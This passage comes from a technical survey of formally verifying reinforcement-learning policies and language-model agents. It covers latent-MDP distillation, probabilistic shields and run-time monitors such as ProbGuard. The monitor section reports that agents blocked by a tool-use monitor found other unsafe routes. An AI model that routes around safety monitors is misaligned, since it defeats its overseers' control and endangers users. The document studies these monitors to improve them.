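A second approach produces a model small enough to check exhaustively. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy that an ordinary deep learning algorithm has already trained. They run it and use the data to train three things together:

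- an encoder φ, which turns each real state into a string of bits, so 13 bits give 8,192 latent states
- a latent MDP, with transition probabilities between these bit strings
- a distilled policy, which imitates the original but sees only the latent state.

Some bits of each latent state hold labels such as "crash", so a real state and its latent state always have the same labels. A model checker can then analyse the distilled policy in the latent MDP. The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so that is the policy to deploy.

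To measure how well the latent MDP matches the environment, Delgrange and colleagues use bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to each group of bisimilar states. Real states almost never match so exactly, and bisimulation distance replaces the yes or no with a number between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy and properties about labels, the distance is

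d(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels, and otherwise

d(s, t) = γ · W(T_π(s, ·), T_π(t, ·))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where d(u, v) is the distance from state u to state v. If two states are 0.04 apart, no discounted property in a broad class can differ by more than 0.04 between them.

For example, suppose slow driving crashes with probability 0.01 on a dry road and 0.03 on an icy one, and leaves the courier on the same road with probability 0.49 in both cases. A probability of 0.02 must then move from the goal to a crash, a distance of 1. If the courier stays on the same road, the distance is still d. With γ = 0.99, this gives d = 0.99 · (0.02 + 0.49d), so d = 0.038. The discounted probabilities of a crash are 0.019 and 0.058, which also differ by d.

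### Where the bound holds

Let L be the average total variation distance between the latent MDP's prediction and the true distribution over next latent states. The average bisimulation distance between a real state and its latent state then satisfies

average of d(s, φ(s)) ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

To see why, let D be this average distance. In one step, the environment and the latent MDP can be paired so that they reach different latent states with average probability L, and the distance is then at most 1. Otherwise, the environment reaches a real state and the latent MDP reaches the corresponding latent state, and the average distance for such pairs is again D. Therefore D ≤ γ(L + D), which gives the bound. The same bound applies to the average difference in the discounted probability of reaching a goal or a failure.

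All these averages weight each state by how often the distilled policy visits it in the real environment over the long run. The bound for a single state is the bound on the average divided by the share of time the policy spends in that state. The first state of a 200-step episode gets 1/200 of the visits, so its distance could be 200 times the average. The bound gives practically no information about a dangerous state that the policy almost never enters.

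Delgrange and colleagues estimate L from real steps, using one minus the probability that the latent MDP gave to the observed next state. About 33,400 independent samples give this estimate to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. The estimate is an upper bound on L, but it can be far too high because it counts randomness in the environment as error. For example, a perfect latent model of the always-slow courier has L = 0, but its estimated loss is 1 − (0.50² + 0.01² + 0.49²) = 0.51.

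Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training. The earlier method minimised a substitute for L and predicted each bit separately, so a model of the courier could give probability 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 to reaching the goal and crashing at once. The new method includes the transition error itself in the training objective and predicts each bit from the bits before it. It distilled policies up to ten times faster, often with performance close to the original. Delgrange and colleagues then used value iteration with γ = 0.99 to compute the discounted probability of failing within an episode:

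| Task | Latent states | Estimated L | Failure in latent MDP | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

The last column multiplies each loss by γ/(1 − γ) = 99. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.01 would require L to be about 0.0001. The failure probabilities are correct for the latent MDPs and may be close to the truth, but the guarantee does not show that they are close. Discounting also lowers them, since a failure after 200 steps counts as only 0.13.

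### Limiting each policy update

In *Deep SPI* (SPI stands for "safe policy improvement"), Delgrange and colleagues limit how far each training update can move the policy. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is greater than 1 and less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability can grow by at most about 1% of its current value per update, so it takes at least 219 updates to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

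This keeps the new policy close to the data on which the model was trained. The difference between its expected return in the environment and in the world model is then at most

N · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) / (1/D − γ)

N is the average episode length under the old policy, and D is the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. L_R and L_P are the average errors in predicted rewards and transitions, measured on the old policy's data. K depends on how sharply the model's rewards and transitions change between nearby latent states. A related theorem gives an error term ζ for the update. If the model predicts that an update improves the return by 0.05 and ζ is 0.02, the real improvement is at least 0.03.

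The theorem addresses the problem of data that follow the policy, but its bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005 and episodes of 100 steps, the bound multiplies the reward error by about 20,000. The bound is also on expected return, so it guarantees a temporal property only if the reward expresses that property.

The practical algorithm doesn't enforce the limit strictly. It adapts PPO, a standard training method that removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far. In a small maze built like the example with two merged states, PPO gave both states the same representation and reached a return of about 4.8. The new algorithm represented them differently and reached about 8. On 57 Atari games, it performed better overall than PPO and an earlier method with a world model, and its transition errors were lower. But when Delgrange and colleagues trained the policy on runs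 generated by the world model, the median score fell below those of both methods. The version that outperformed them uses the world model to improve its representation of states and learns its policy from real experience.

### Testing the model implied by an agent's choices

An agent's choices can also reveal whether it has an accurate model of a particular transition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an agent two goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a mechanic puts the courier back on the road after every crash, and the courier can aim for either exactly r or exactly r + 1 crashes in 49 slow attempts. An agent that chooses optimally prefers r once (r + 1)/50 exceeds the crash probability, so the value of r at which its choice switches reveals that probability to within 0.01. Reducing the error to at most 0.001 requires goals with 499 attempts.

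The method can therefore test the transitions that matter for a task without requiring the whole model to be accurate. It applies to finite environments and deterministic policies that can pursue many different goals. The algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can test an agent in a known environment but cannot find the transition probabilities of an unknown one.

### A verifier that runs throughout learning

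In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes running a verifier throughout learning instead of only after training. The verifier would track how much errors in the world model could change the probability of satisfying the requirement. If the safety margin became too small, it could reject a policy update or direct the agent to collect more data. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the training data contain no forklifts there. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

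For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write the world model as a PRISM program:

1. The language model turns instructions and early observations into a temporal formula or a set of smaller tasks.
2. It writes a PRISM program that describes how the new environment seems to work.
3. A model checker such as Storm checks the program against the formula and may return a counterexample.
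4. The language model revises the program or the tasks, and the agent derives a policy from them.
5. The agent runs the policy, collects new observations and starts again.

The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. Some parts of the proposed loop exist, including limits on policy updates and finite latent models with measured errors. The complete loop is still a proposal, as are error estimates that stay valid when the policy changes. Delgrange expects inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow over repeated revisions.

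A PRISM program would remove the need to read a neural network, but it wouldn't make up for missing data. For example, the shortcut would pass the check if the language model left the forklifts out of the program.

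## Can the checker block unsafe actions during learning and use?

Checking a policy after training cannot prevent crashes during training. If the transition probabilities are known, a model checker can compute the risk of every action in advance, and a shield can block the riskiest ones at each step. These risks are exact, whereas shields for neural world models rely on sampled futures. But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a run, and a shield that does limit the total must sometimes block actions by agents that are already safe.

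### From value iteration to a shield

The risk of action a in state s is the probability of a crash if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′)

Value iteration computes V_min(s′), the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from s′. For the courier's start state, it is 0.0196, the crash probability of the always-slow policy.

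| Action | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.0196 | 0.0510 |
| slow | 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

A shield that requires a 0.97 probability of staying safe allows a risk of at most 0.03, so it blocks fast driving. The checker computes the risks once, and during training the shield only looks them up. The model can leave out the rewards, which the agent learns by trial and error.

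A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it with a permitted one if it is blocked. With a threshold of 0.01, neither of the courier's actions would pass, so the shield needs a fallback, usually the least risky action.

### An early version: plans checked by PRISM

An earlier method restricted the agent to a plan instead of judging single actions. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, used three stages:

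1. Build a small abstract MDP from partial knowledge of the problem.
2. Generate abstract policies at random, and use PRISM to find those that meet the requirements.
3. Choose one of these, and let the agent learn the details using only actions that agree with it.

In their first case study, a robot collects flags in a building and must reach the exit without being caught by a security camera. The full MDP has 14,976 states. The abstract one treats each room as a single place and has 448. The robot had to reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. Of 10,000 random abstract policies, 14 met both requirements, and Mason and colleagues trained agents with three of them:

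| Restriction | Probability of reaching the exit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| plan A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| plan B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| plan C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

The restricted agents learned in 100,000 episodes. The unrestricted agent trained for 20 million, and training it for a billion did not improve its policy. Plan C improved both safety and reward because it guided the search. Plan A also improved safety, but it earned 29% less reward than the unrestricted agent.

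The second case study is a system that gives voice prompts to a person with dementia who is washing their hands. It calls a caregiver after too many mistakes. The system had to call the caregiver in 5% to 20% of cases, to give the person regular attention without overburdening the staff. In PRISM, 786 of 10,000 abstract policies met this requirement. The three trained agents called the caregiver with probabilities of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18, compared with 0.0004 for an unrestricted agent. But learning runs took 100 million episodes instead of one million. The abstract policies ruled out prompts in many states, so the agents had fewer chances to learn which voice worked best.

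The guarantee holds only once the agent has learned the best way to carry out its plan. The abstract model assumes that the robot passes each camera where it is least likely to be detected. For one camera, the probability of detection is 0.06 there and 0.18 in direct view, so a robot that has not yet learned where to walk can face three times the risk assumed in the model.

### Shields for single actions

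Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 every action passes. For the courier, the shield blocks fast driving if δ is above 0.0196/0.0510 = 0.385. The safest action always passes, so this shield needs no fallback. However, if the safest action has a risk of 0, any positive δ blocks every action with any risk, however small.

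Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting their moves in small mazes. The dots affect only the score, and leaving them out reduced the model of the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². This was still too large to check as a whole, so Storm computed the risk over the next ten steps separately for each situation. The largest maze required 269,426 such checks and took about five and a half hours. These are the win rates over 300 training episodes:

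| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The average score rose in all four mazes. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

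A strict shield can also keep an agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower δ when progress stops, which allows riskier actions, and restore it when progress resumes.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

The shield calculates an action's risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. It makes the same assumption again at the next step, so the agent can take another risk.

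Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that crashes with probability 0.01. The best achievable probability of staying safe is 1, and each shortcut reduces it by 1%. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits every shortcut, so a robot that takes all ten stays safe with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. Its total risk is 0.096, almost ten times the threshold. If it took the shortcut at each of 100 junctions, its probability of staying safe would be 0.37.

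The same happens to the courier on a smaller scale. With a threshold of 0.052, the shield permits fast driving because its risk is 0.0510 if the courier drives slowly afterwards. But the shield permits it again on every attempt, and a courier who always drives fast crashes with probability 0.0526, which is above the threshold.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They suggest that a stricter shield could assume the worst later behaviour instead of the safest, but this may leave the agent with no permitted action.

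For a finished policy, one can include the shield in the induced Markov chain and compute the total risk directly. During training the policy keeps changing, so the shield has to work for every policy the agent might try.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine two requirements for a shield:

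- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent proposes, the total risk with the shield stays within the limit.
- **Permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that is already within the limit.

If the limit is 0, a shield that permits only actions with no risk meets both. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can meet both.

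A courier example illustrates the proof. Traffic sends the courier down the left or right street, each with probability 0.5. Each street has a safe detour and a shortcut that crashes with probability 0.02. The limit on the total risk is 0.01.

| Policy | Total risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on the left street only | 0.01 | yes |
| Shortcut on the right street only | 0.01 | yes |
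| Shortcut on both streets | 0.02 | no |

Suppose the courier is on the left street and proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the shortcut in runs that go right, which interferes with the second policy. The limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only the current one.

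Heck and colleagues describe three responses to this problem. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the other street, so it permits both shortcuts and can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other street and blocks both shortcuts. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. One example is a shield that permits only the left shortcut.

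Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. Their algorithm instead approaches a saturated shield step by step, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions. For each choice in a log of the agent's behaviour, it computes the highest total risk that any policy could have if the shield also permitted that choice. It adds the choice only if this risk is within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because adding one shortcut rules out the other.

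An online version makes these additions between training episodes. Making them during an episode would be unsafe, because the shield would permit the left shortcut in runs that go left and the right shortcut in runs that go right, and the total risk would be 0.02.

Heck and colleagues compared their shields with older ones. The table shows some results for agents trained only for reward. The per-action shield permits any action that adds no more than a fixed amount to the lowest achievable risk. Each percentage is the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted.

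| Model and limit | Risk without shield | Zero-risk shield | Per-action shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | risk 0, 2% | risk 0, 2% | risk 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | risk 0, 77% | risk 0.479, 100% | risk 0.050, 85% |
| Drone, 0.2 | 0.240 | risk 0, 21% | risk 0.240, 100% | risk 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone model, 0.2 | 0.912 | risk 0, 16% | risk 0.139, 92% | risk 0.200, 74% |

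The new shield stayed within every limit and permitted more actions than the zero-risk shield. In the larger drone model, the per-action shield was safer and more permissive, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The new shield also restricts agents that don't need one. A cautious drone agent had a risk of 0.014, well within a limit of 0.05, but the new shield still blocked about 15% of its actions.

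The new shields also need more memory, up to about 430 MB compared with at most 14 MB for the older ones. Even the slowest could check about 700 actions per second.

### A shielding tool, and games against an opponent

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library based on Storm. The user supplies a PRISM model, a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action and connects the shield to standard training software. The user usually also has to write a function that maps the agent's observations to model states. The accompanying software generates the PRISM model automatically for a collection of grid worlds.

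The tool also handles stochastic games. In these, it computes each risk by assuming the worst-case opponent. This is suitable when the opponent's behaviour is unknown, but it can make the shield much stricter.

Pranger and Könighofer tested both kinds of model, with five training runs per setting. In the first, an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, the agent must avoid a patrolling opponent, and the threshold was 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

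These shields limit the risk of each action. A threshold of 0 keeps the total risk at 0 if the agent starts in a state where zero risk is possible, because every permitted action leads only to states where this is still possible. The positive thresholds in the lava experiment do not limit the total risk in this way. The tool also has to list every state of the model, so it works only for small state spaces.

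### Recovery policies and risk budgets

Another way to limit the total risk is to divide it among the steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. Each step t has a risk budget ε_t, and the budgets add up to at most ε, the limit for the whole run. The task policy may act only if the risk of taking its action and then following the backup policy is below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

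Suppose the courier has a total limit of 0.06, with a budget of 0.052 for the first attempt and 0.008 for all later ones. It may drive fast once, at a risk of 0.0510, and must then drive slowly. Dividing the budget equally can block actions that the total limit would allow. If the robot with ten junctions has a limit of 0.05 and divides it equally, each junction gets 0.005 and the shield blocks every shortcut, even though the robot could have taken five of them with a total risk of 0.049.

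Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem is that the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is also below ε. The proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the task policy first acts. Suppose ε is 0.10 and two steps have budgets of 0.05 each. The robot must first cross a bridge where it crashes with probability 0.09. This exceeds the first budget, so the backup policy takes over, but it must cross the same bridge. The task policy may then take a shortcut with a risk of 0.04. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 0.126, which is above ε. The limit holds if the backup policy's initial risk and all the step budgets add up to at most ε.

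*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) lets the agent divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. The courier with two streets could assign 0.02 to the left street and 0 to the right, which averages 0.01. It could then take the shortcut on the left but not on the right. Declaring this split in advance gives the shield the information it otherwise lacks, but makes the agent's decision more complicated to learn. In each of four environments with known transition probabilities, the simpler recovery method earned more reward, for example 26.3 compared with 19.0 in one grid world. Both methods met the safety requirements to within measurement error.

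### When the safety model has to be learned

The recovery method can also estimate the transition probabilities from counts. Its guarantee then requires the agent to try every action in every state, including the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to block. The number of tries needed for each action in each state grows with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps the check covers and ε′ is the permitted error, which must be smaller than the step budget. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, this factor is 100 million. A version without a model learns the risks by Q-learning, and its guarantee holds only in the limit. In experiments on small environments, both versions usually reached the required safety by the end of training, and most failures occurred in the larger state spaces.

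Interval MDPs allow a shield to account for uncertainty in the data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, which gives a PAC guarantee for the real environment. The paper proves that its shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in this worst case, so the shield must work differently from those covered by Heck and colleagues' theorem. The shielded agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a fixed set of past data, so building it requires no new exploration.

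For continuous states, *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) divides the state space into regions and computes intervals that cover the learning error and the differences within each region. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated spacecraft with six state variables. The guarantee requires smooth dynamics and bounded noise, because unbounded noise would eventually push the system out of any bounded safe region.

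### How shields change what the agent learns

A shield can reduce reward even if its model is exact. If the shield blocks fast driving, the courier needs almost twice as many attempts on average.

A post-shield can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the courier proposes "fast", the shield substitutes "slow", and the learning algorithm credits the result to "fast". Both actions then appear equally good, so the agent may keep proposing "fast". If someone later removes the shield, the crash probability rises from 0.0196 to 0.0526.

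Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by giving every rejected action a value of 0. Their convergence proof requires non-negative rewards, because if each attempt carried a penalty, a rejected action's value of 0 could be the highest available. A pre-shield avoids the problem by never offering the blocked action, but it needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions.

Errors in the safety model can also persist. If the model gives fast driving a crash probability of 0.05 when the true value is 0.005, the shield blocks fast driving and the agent never collects the data that would reveal the error. If the two values are swapped, the shield permits fast driving, and only crashes can reveal the error.

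## Can language-model agents be checked in the same way?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as calling a software tool or moving a robot. Its choices can depend on everything in a long conversation, but a model checker needs a manageable list of states, each containing all the relevant history. Researchers have dealt with this by showing the language model only the current state, treating the whole text so far as the state, or reducing an agent's recorded behaviour to a few true-or-false facts.

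### A language model as the policy

In an environment written in PRISM, a language model can simply take the place of the trained network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to do this. For every state that the chain reaches, the tool takes four steps:

1. An encoder writes a prompt that describes the task, gives the current values of the state variables and asks for one action.
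2. The language model answers. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer.
3. A parser looks for a valid action in the answer. If it finds none, it can substitute a default action.
4. The tool adds the possible results of that action to the chain.

Storm then checks the finished chain. The result applies to the language model, the prompt and the parser together. Suppose a model answers "drive carefully" instead of "slow", and the courier's default action is "fast". The check then returns 0.947, although the answer clearly fits the policy that scores 0.980.

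Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent on a frozen lake must reach a frisbee without slipping into a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure.

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
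| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The paper compares the language models with trained networks, not with the best possible policies. For the taxi and the trader, the trained networks have the lowest possible risk, 0. The lake is small enough to solve by hand. Each move has a 1/3 chance of going in the intended direction and a 1/3 chance of slipping to each side. The best policy reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17, or about 0.82, which leaves a risk of 0.18, the same as the trained network's.

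Mistral's policy has a risk of 0 on the lake, but it never reaches the frisbee, so it is not an improvement. The only way to avoid all risk is to answer "up" in every cell of the top row, where the agent slides back and forth forever. Mistral's chain has exactly the four states and ten transitions that this produces. Checking a requirement such as P≥0.8[¬water U frisbee] would have exposed the problem. The trader's result has the same limitation, since a trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt.

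These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence of what language models can do today. The method's running time is a more lasting problem, because every state requires its own query. DeepSeek's 17-state chain for the lake took over four hours. At one second per answer, a chain with a million states would take more than 11 days. The method in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* avoids these queries by having the language model write a small network once, which Storm then checks.

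The Markov assumption holds here because each prompt contains only the current state. The check therefore does not cover an agent that remembers earlier steps.

### Text generation as a Markov chain

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. If the state is the complete text so far, generation is exactly a Markov chain, because the probabilities of the next token depend only on the state. But the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token continuations.

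Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use a tool that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches at least α or it has k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a final state that represents all the omitted tokens. For example, if the most likely tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.08, the tool keeps all three when α = 0.9. If k = 2, it keeps only the first two, and 0.15 goes to the final state.

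A scoring function then gives each text a whole number, such as its similarity to a protected passage, so that a PCTL formula can refer to the score.

The rule works because language models often concentrate their probability on a few tokens. In a test on 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of over 90% on average for the Gemma models, though Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. Even so, the chains grow quickly. For five tokens from Mistral 7B, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain had about 255,000 states and took over six hours to build and another seven to check.

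The losses also add up over the steps. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, give a simple bound: if the limit of k tokens never cuts the selection short, the chain keeps at least α^L of the probability over L tokens. These are the guaranteed shares for three settings that Gross and colleagues used:

| α | Tokens | Share kept, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.59 |
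| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.006 |

The discarded texts count as not reaching the outcome, so the computed probability of reaching it is a lower bound. Adding all the discarded probability gives the upper bound. One test used the opening words of a famous novel as the prompt and checked whether the next five tokens closely matched the original. With α = 0.9, the computed probability was 0.06 for Gemma 2B and 0.33 for Gemma 7B. The chain may have discarded 0.41 or more of the probability, so the true value for Gemma 2B could be 0.47. The results therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the larger model is more likely to reproduce the passage.

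Kapoor and colleagues used the same kind of truncated chain to study undesired outputs. The four models they compared all refused a set of requests when giving their single most likely answer, but the probability of undesired outputs still differed between the models by a factor of about 100. Checking only the most likely answer misses this risk, just as checking only a stochastic policy's most likely action made the video-game climber look perfectly safe.

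This method works only for very short texts. Even if each step keeps 99% of the probability, the guaranteed share falls to 0.37 after 100 tokens and to 0.00004 after 1,000. The chain also never returns to an earlier state, because each new token makes a different text and each text is a separate state. The courier's chain is small because a failed attempt returns it to an earlier state. For an agent, the chain would also need the probability of every reply from a tool or user, which the language model does not provide.

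### Learning a chain from recorded behaviour

Agents that run for many steps need a coarser description. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, reduce each moment of a run to a few predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "it has been away for ten minutes". Three predicates give at most eight states, and the method works in five steps:

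1. Record complete runs of the agent.
2. Translate every moment into its combination of true and false predicates.
3. Count how often each combination follows each other one. In the paper's example, the agent turns on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of 0.168.
4. Use PRISM to compute the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. While the agent runs, look up this probability for the current state and intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

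An intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Looking up stored probabilities takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states, much less time than a language model needs to answer.

To correct for events missing from the data, the counting step adds one imaginary observation for every transition that an expert considers possible. Suppose the courier makes 50 slow attempts, with 26 deliveries and no crash. Plain counting gives a success probability of 1. With the correction, the crash probability becomes 1/53 and the success probability becomes 27/28 = 0.964, somewhat below the true 0.980.

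Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevents almost all unsafe behaviour, but at least 87% of its runs are safe but incomplete. Warnings allow about as many completed tasks as the most lenient stopping rule, with half as many unsafe runs.

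Other monitors have a similar drawback. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents that use software tools to handle transactions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

ProbGuard needs only a record of states, so its developers also applied it to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, it always warned before the violation. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning time in the paper, 38.66 seconds, comes from θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. The developers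 attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict threshold and partly to estimation errors. The training data may also contribute, since the developers learned the chains from scenarios designed to produce violations.

### What the PAC guarantee would take

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove a PAC guarantee for the computed safety probability. How much data it requires depends on how strongly an error in one transition can affect the final answer. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs each, compared with the 30 in the experiments.

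Driving is harder because the car's abstract state stays the same in over 99.9% of control cycles, and small errors build up over such long stretches. This makes the bound impractical, so the developers drop the imaginary observations and accept a weaker guarantee. The weaker guarantee needs 185 to 1,016 runs, but any transition missing from the data again gets probability 0.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say that 30 runs do not certify anything and that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. The proof may also need correcting, because the algorithm tests its stopping condition after every run without dividing the confidence budget among those tests.

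Another problem is that the chain describes the agent and its environment together, so a new version of the language model can change every probability in it, as can the monitor's own warnings. ProbGuard does not update the chain while the agent runs. An MDP would separate the agent's choices from their results, so estimates of the environment's behaviour could remain valid when the agent changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists AgentGuard, another run-time verification tool for agents, among systems that address local problems within a single execution, and notes that nobody has yet connected such monitors to requirements, simulation and audit evidence.

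### When the predicates leave out what the agent remembers

Using a learned chain means assuming that the current predicates contain everything relevant from the past. An agent with a long context can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the household robot makes ten trips out of the kitchen, and a run ends if the robot leaves the stove on. In half of the runs, the user reminds the robot at the start to switch off the stove, but no predicate records the reminder. The robot always switches off the stove in these runs. In the other half, it forgets with probability 0.2 on each trip.

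With unlimited data, counting gives a probability of 0.062 that the robot forgets on any trip. The chain's probability of ten safe trips is then 0.53, close to the true average of 0.55. But the true probability is 1 with the reminder and 0.11 without it. The monitor shows 0.53 at the start in both cases, so it intervenes in both or neither. More data would not help, because the reminder is recorded in the conversation and not in the states.

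Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results and say that the PAC guarantee does not cover a poor choice of predicates. In the example, a predicate for the reminder would solve the problem. But each added predicate can double the number of states, so 20 predicates allow about a million states. Someone also has to know in advance which parts of a conversation will matter.

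*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests the assumption instead. Its method groups an agent's steps into states such as "plan", "call a tool" and "retry", and estimates the probability of success within a given number of steps. It does not predict violations at run time. Before anyone uses the chain, it has to pass two tests:

- **Timing:** the chain must predict how long successful runs take.
- **Memory:** the chain must explain the data better than a larger chain that also remembers the previous state, after a penalty for the larger chain's extra parameters.

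If either test fails, the paper recommends new features, separate chains for different parts of the data, or a richer model. On 15 artificial data sets in which the next state depended on the previous two, the timing test found no problem in any of them, while the memory test rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict the overall timing well and still be wrong about how the agent behaves. Both tests accepted all 30 data sets generated from true Markov chains.

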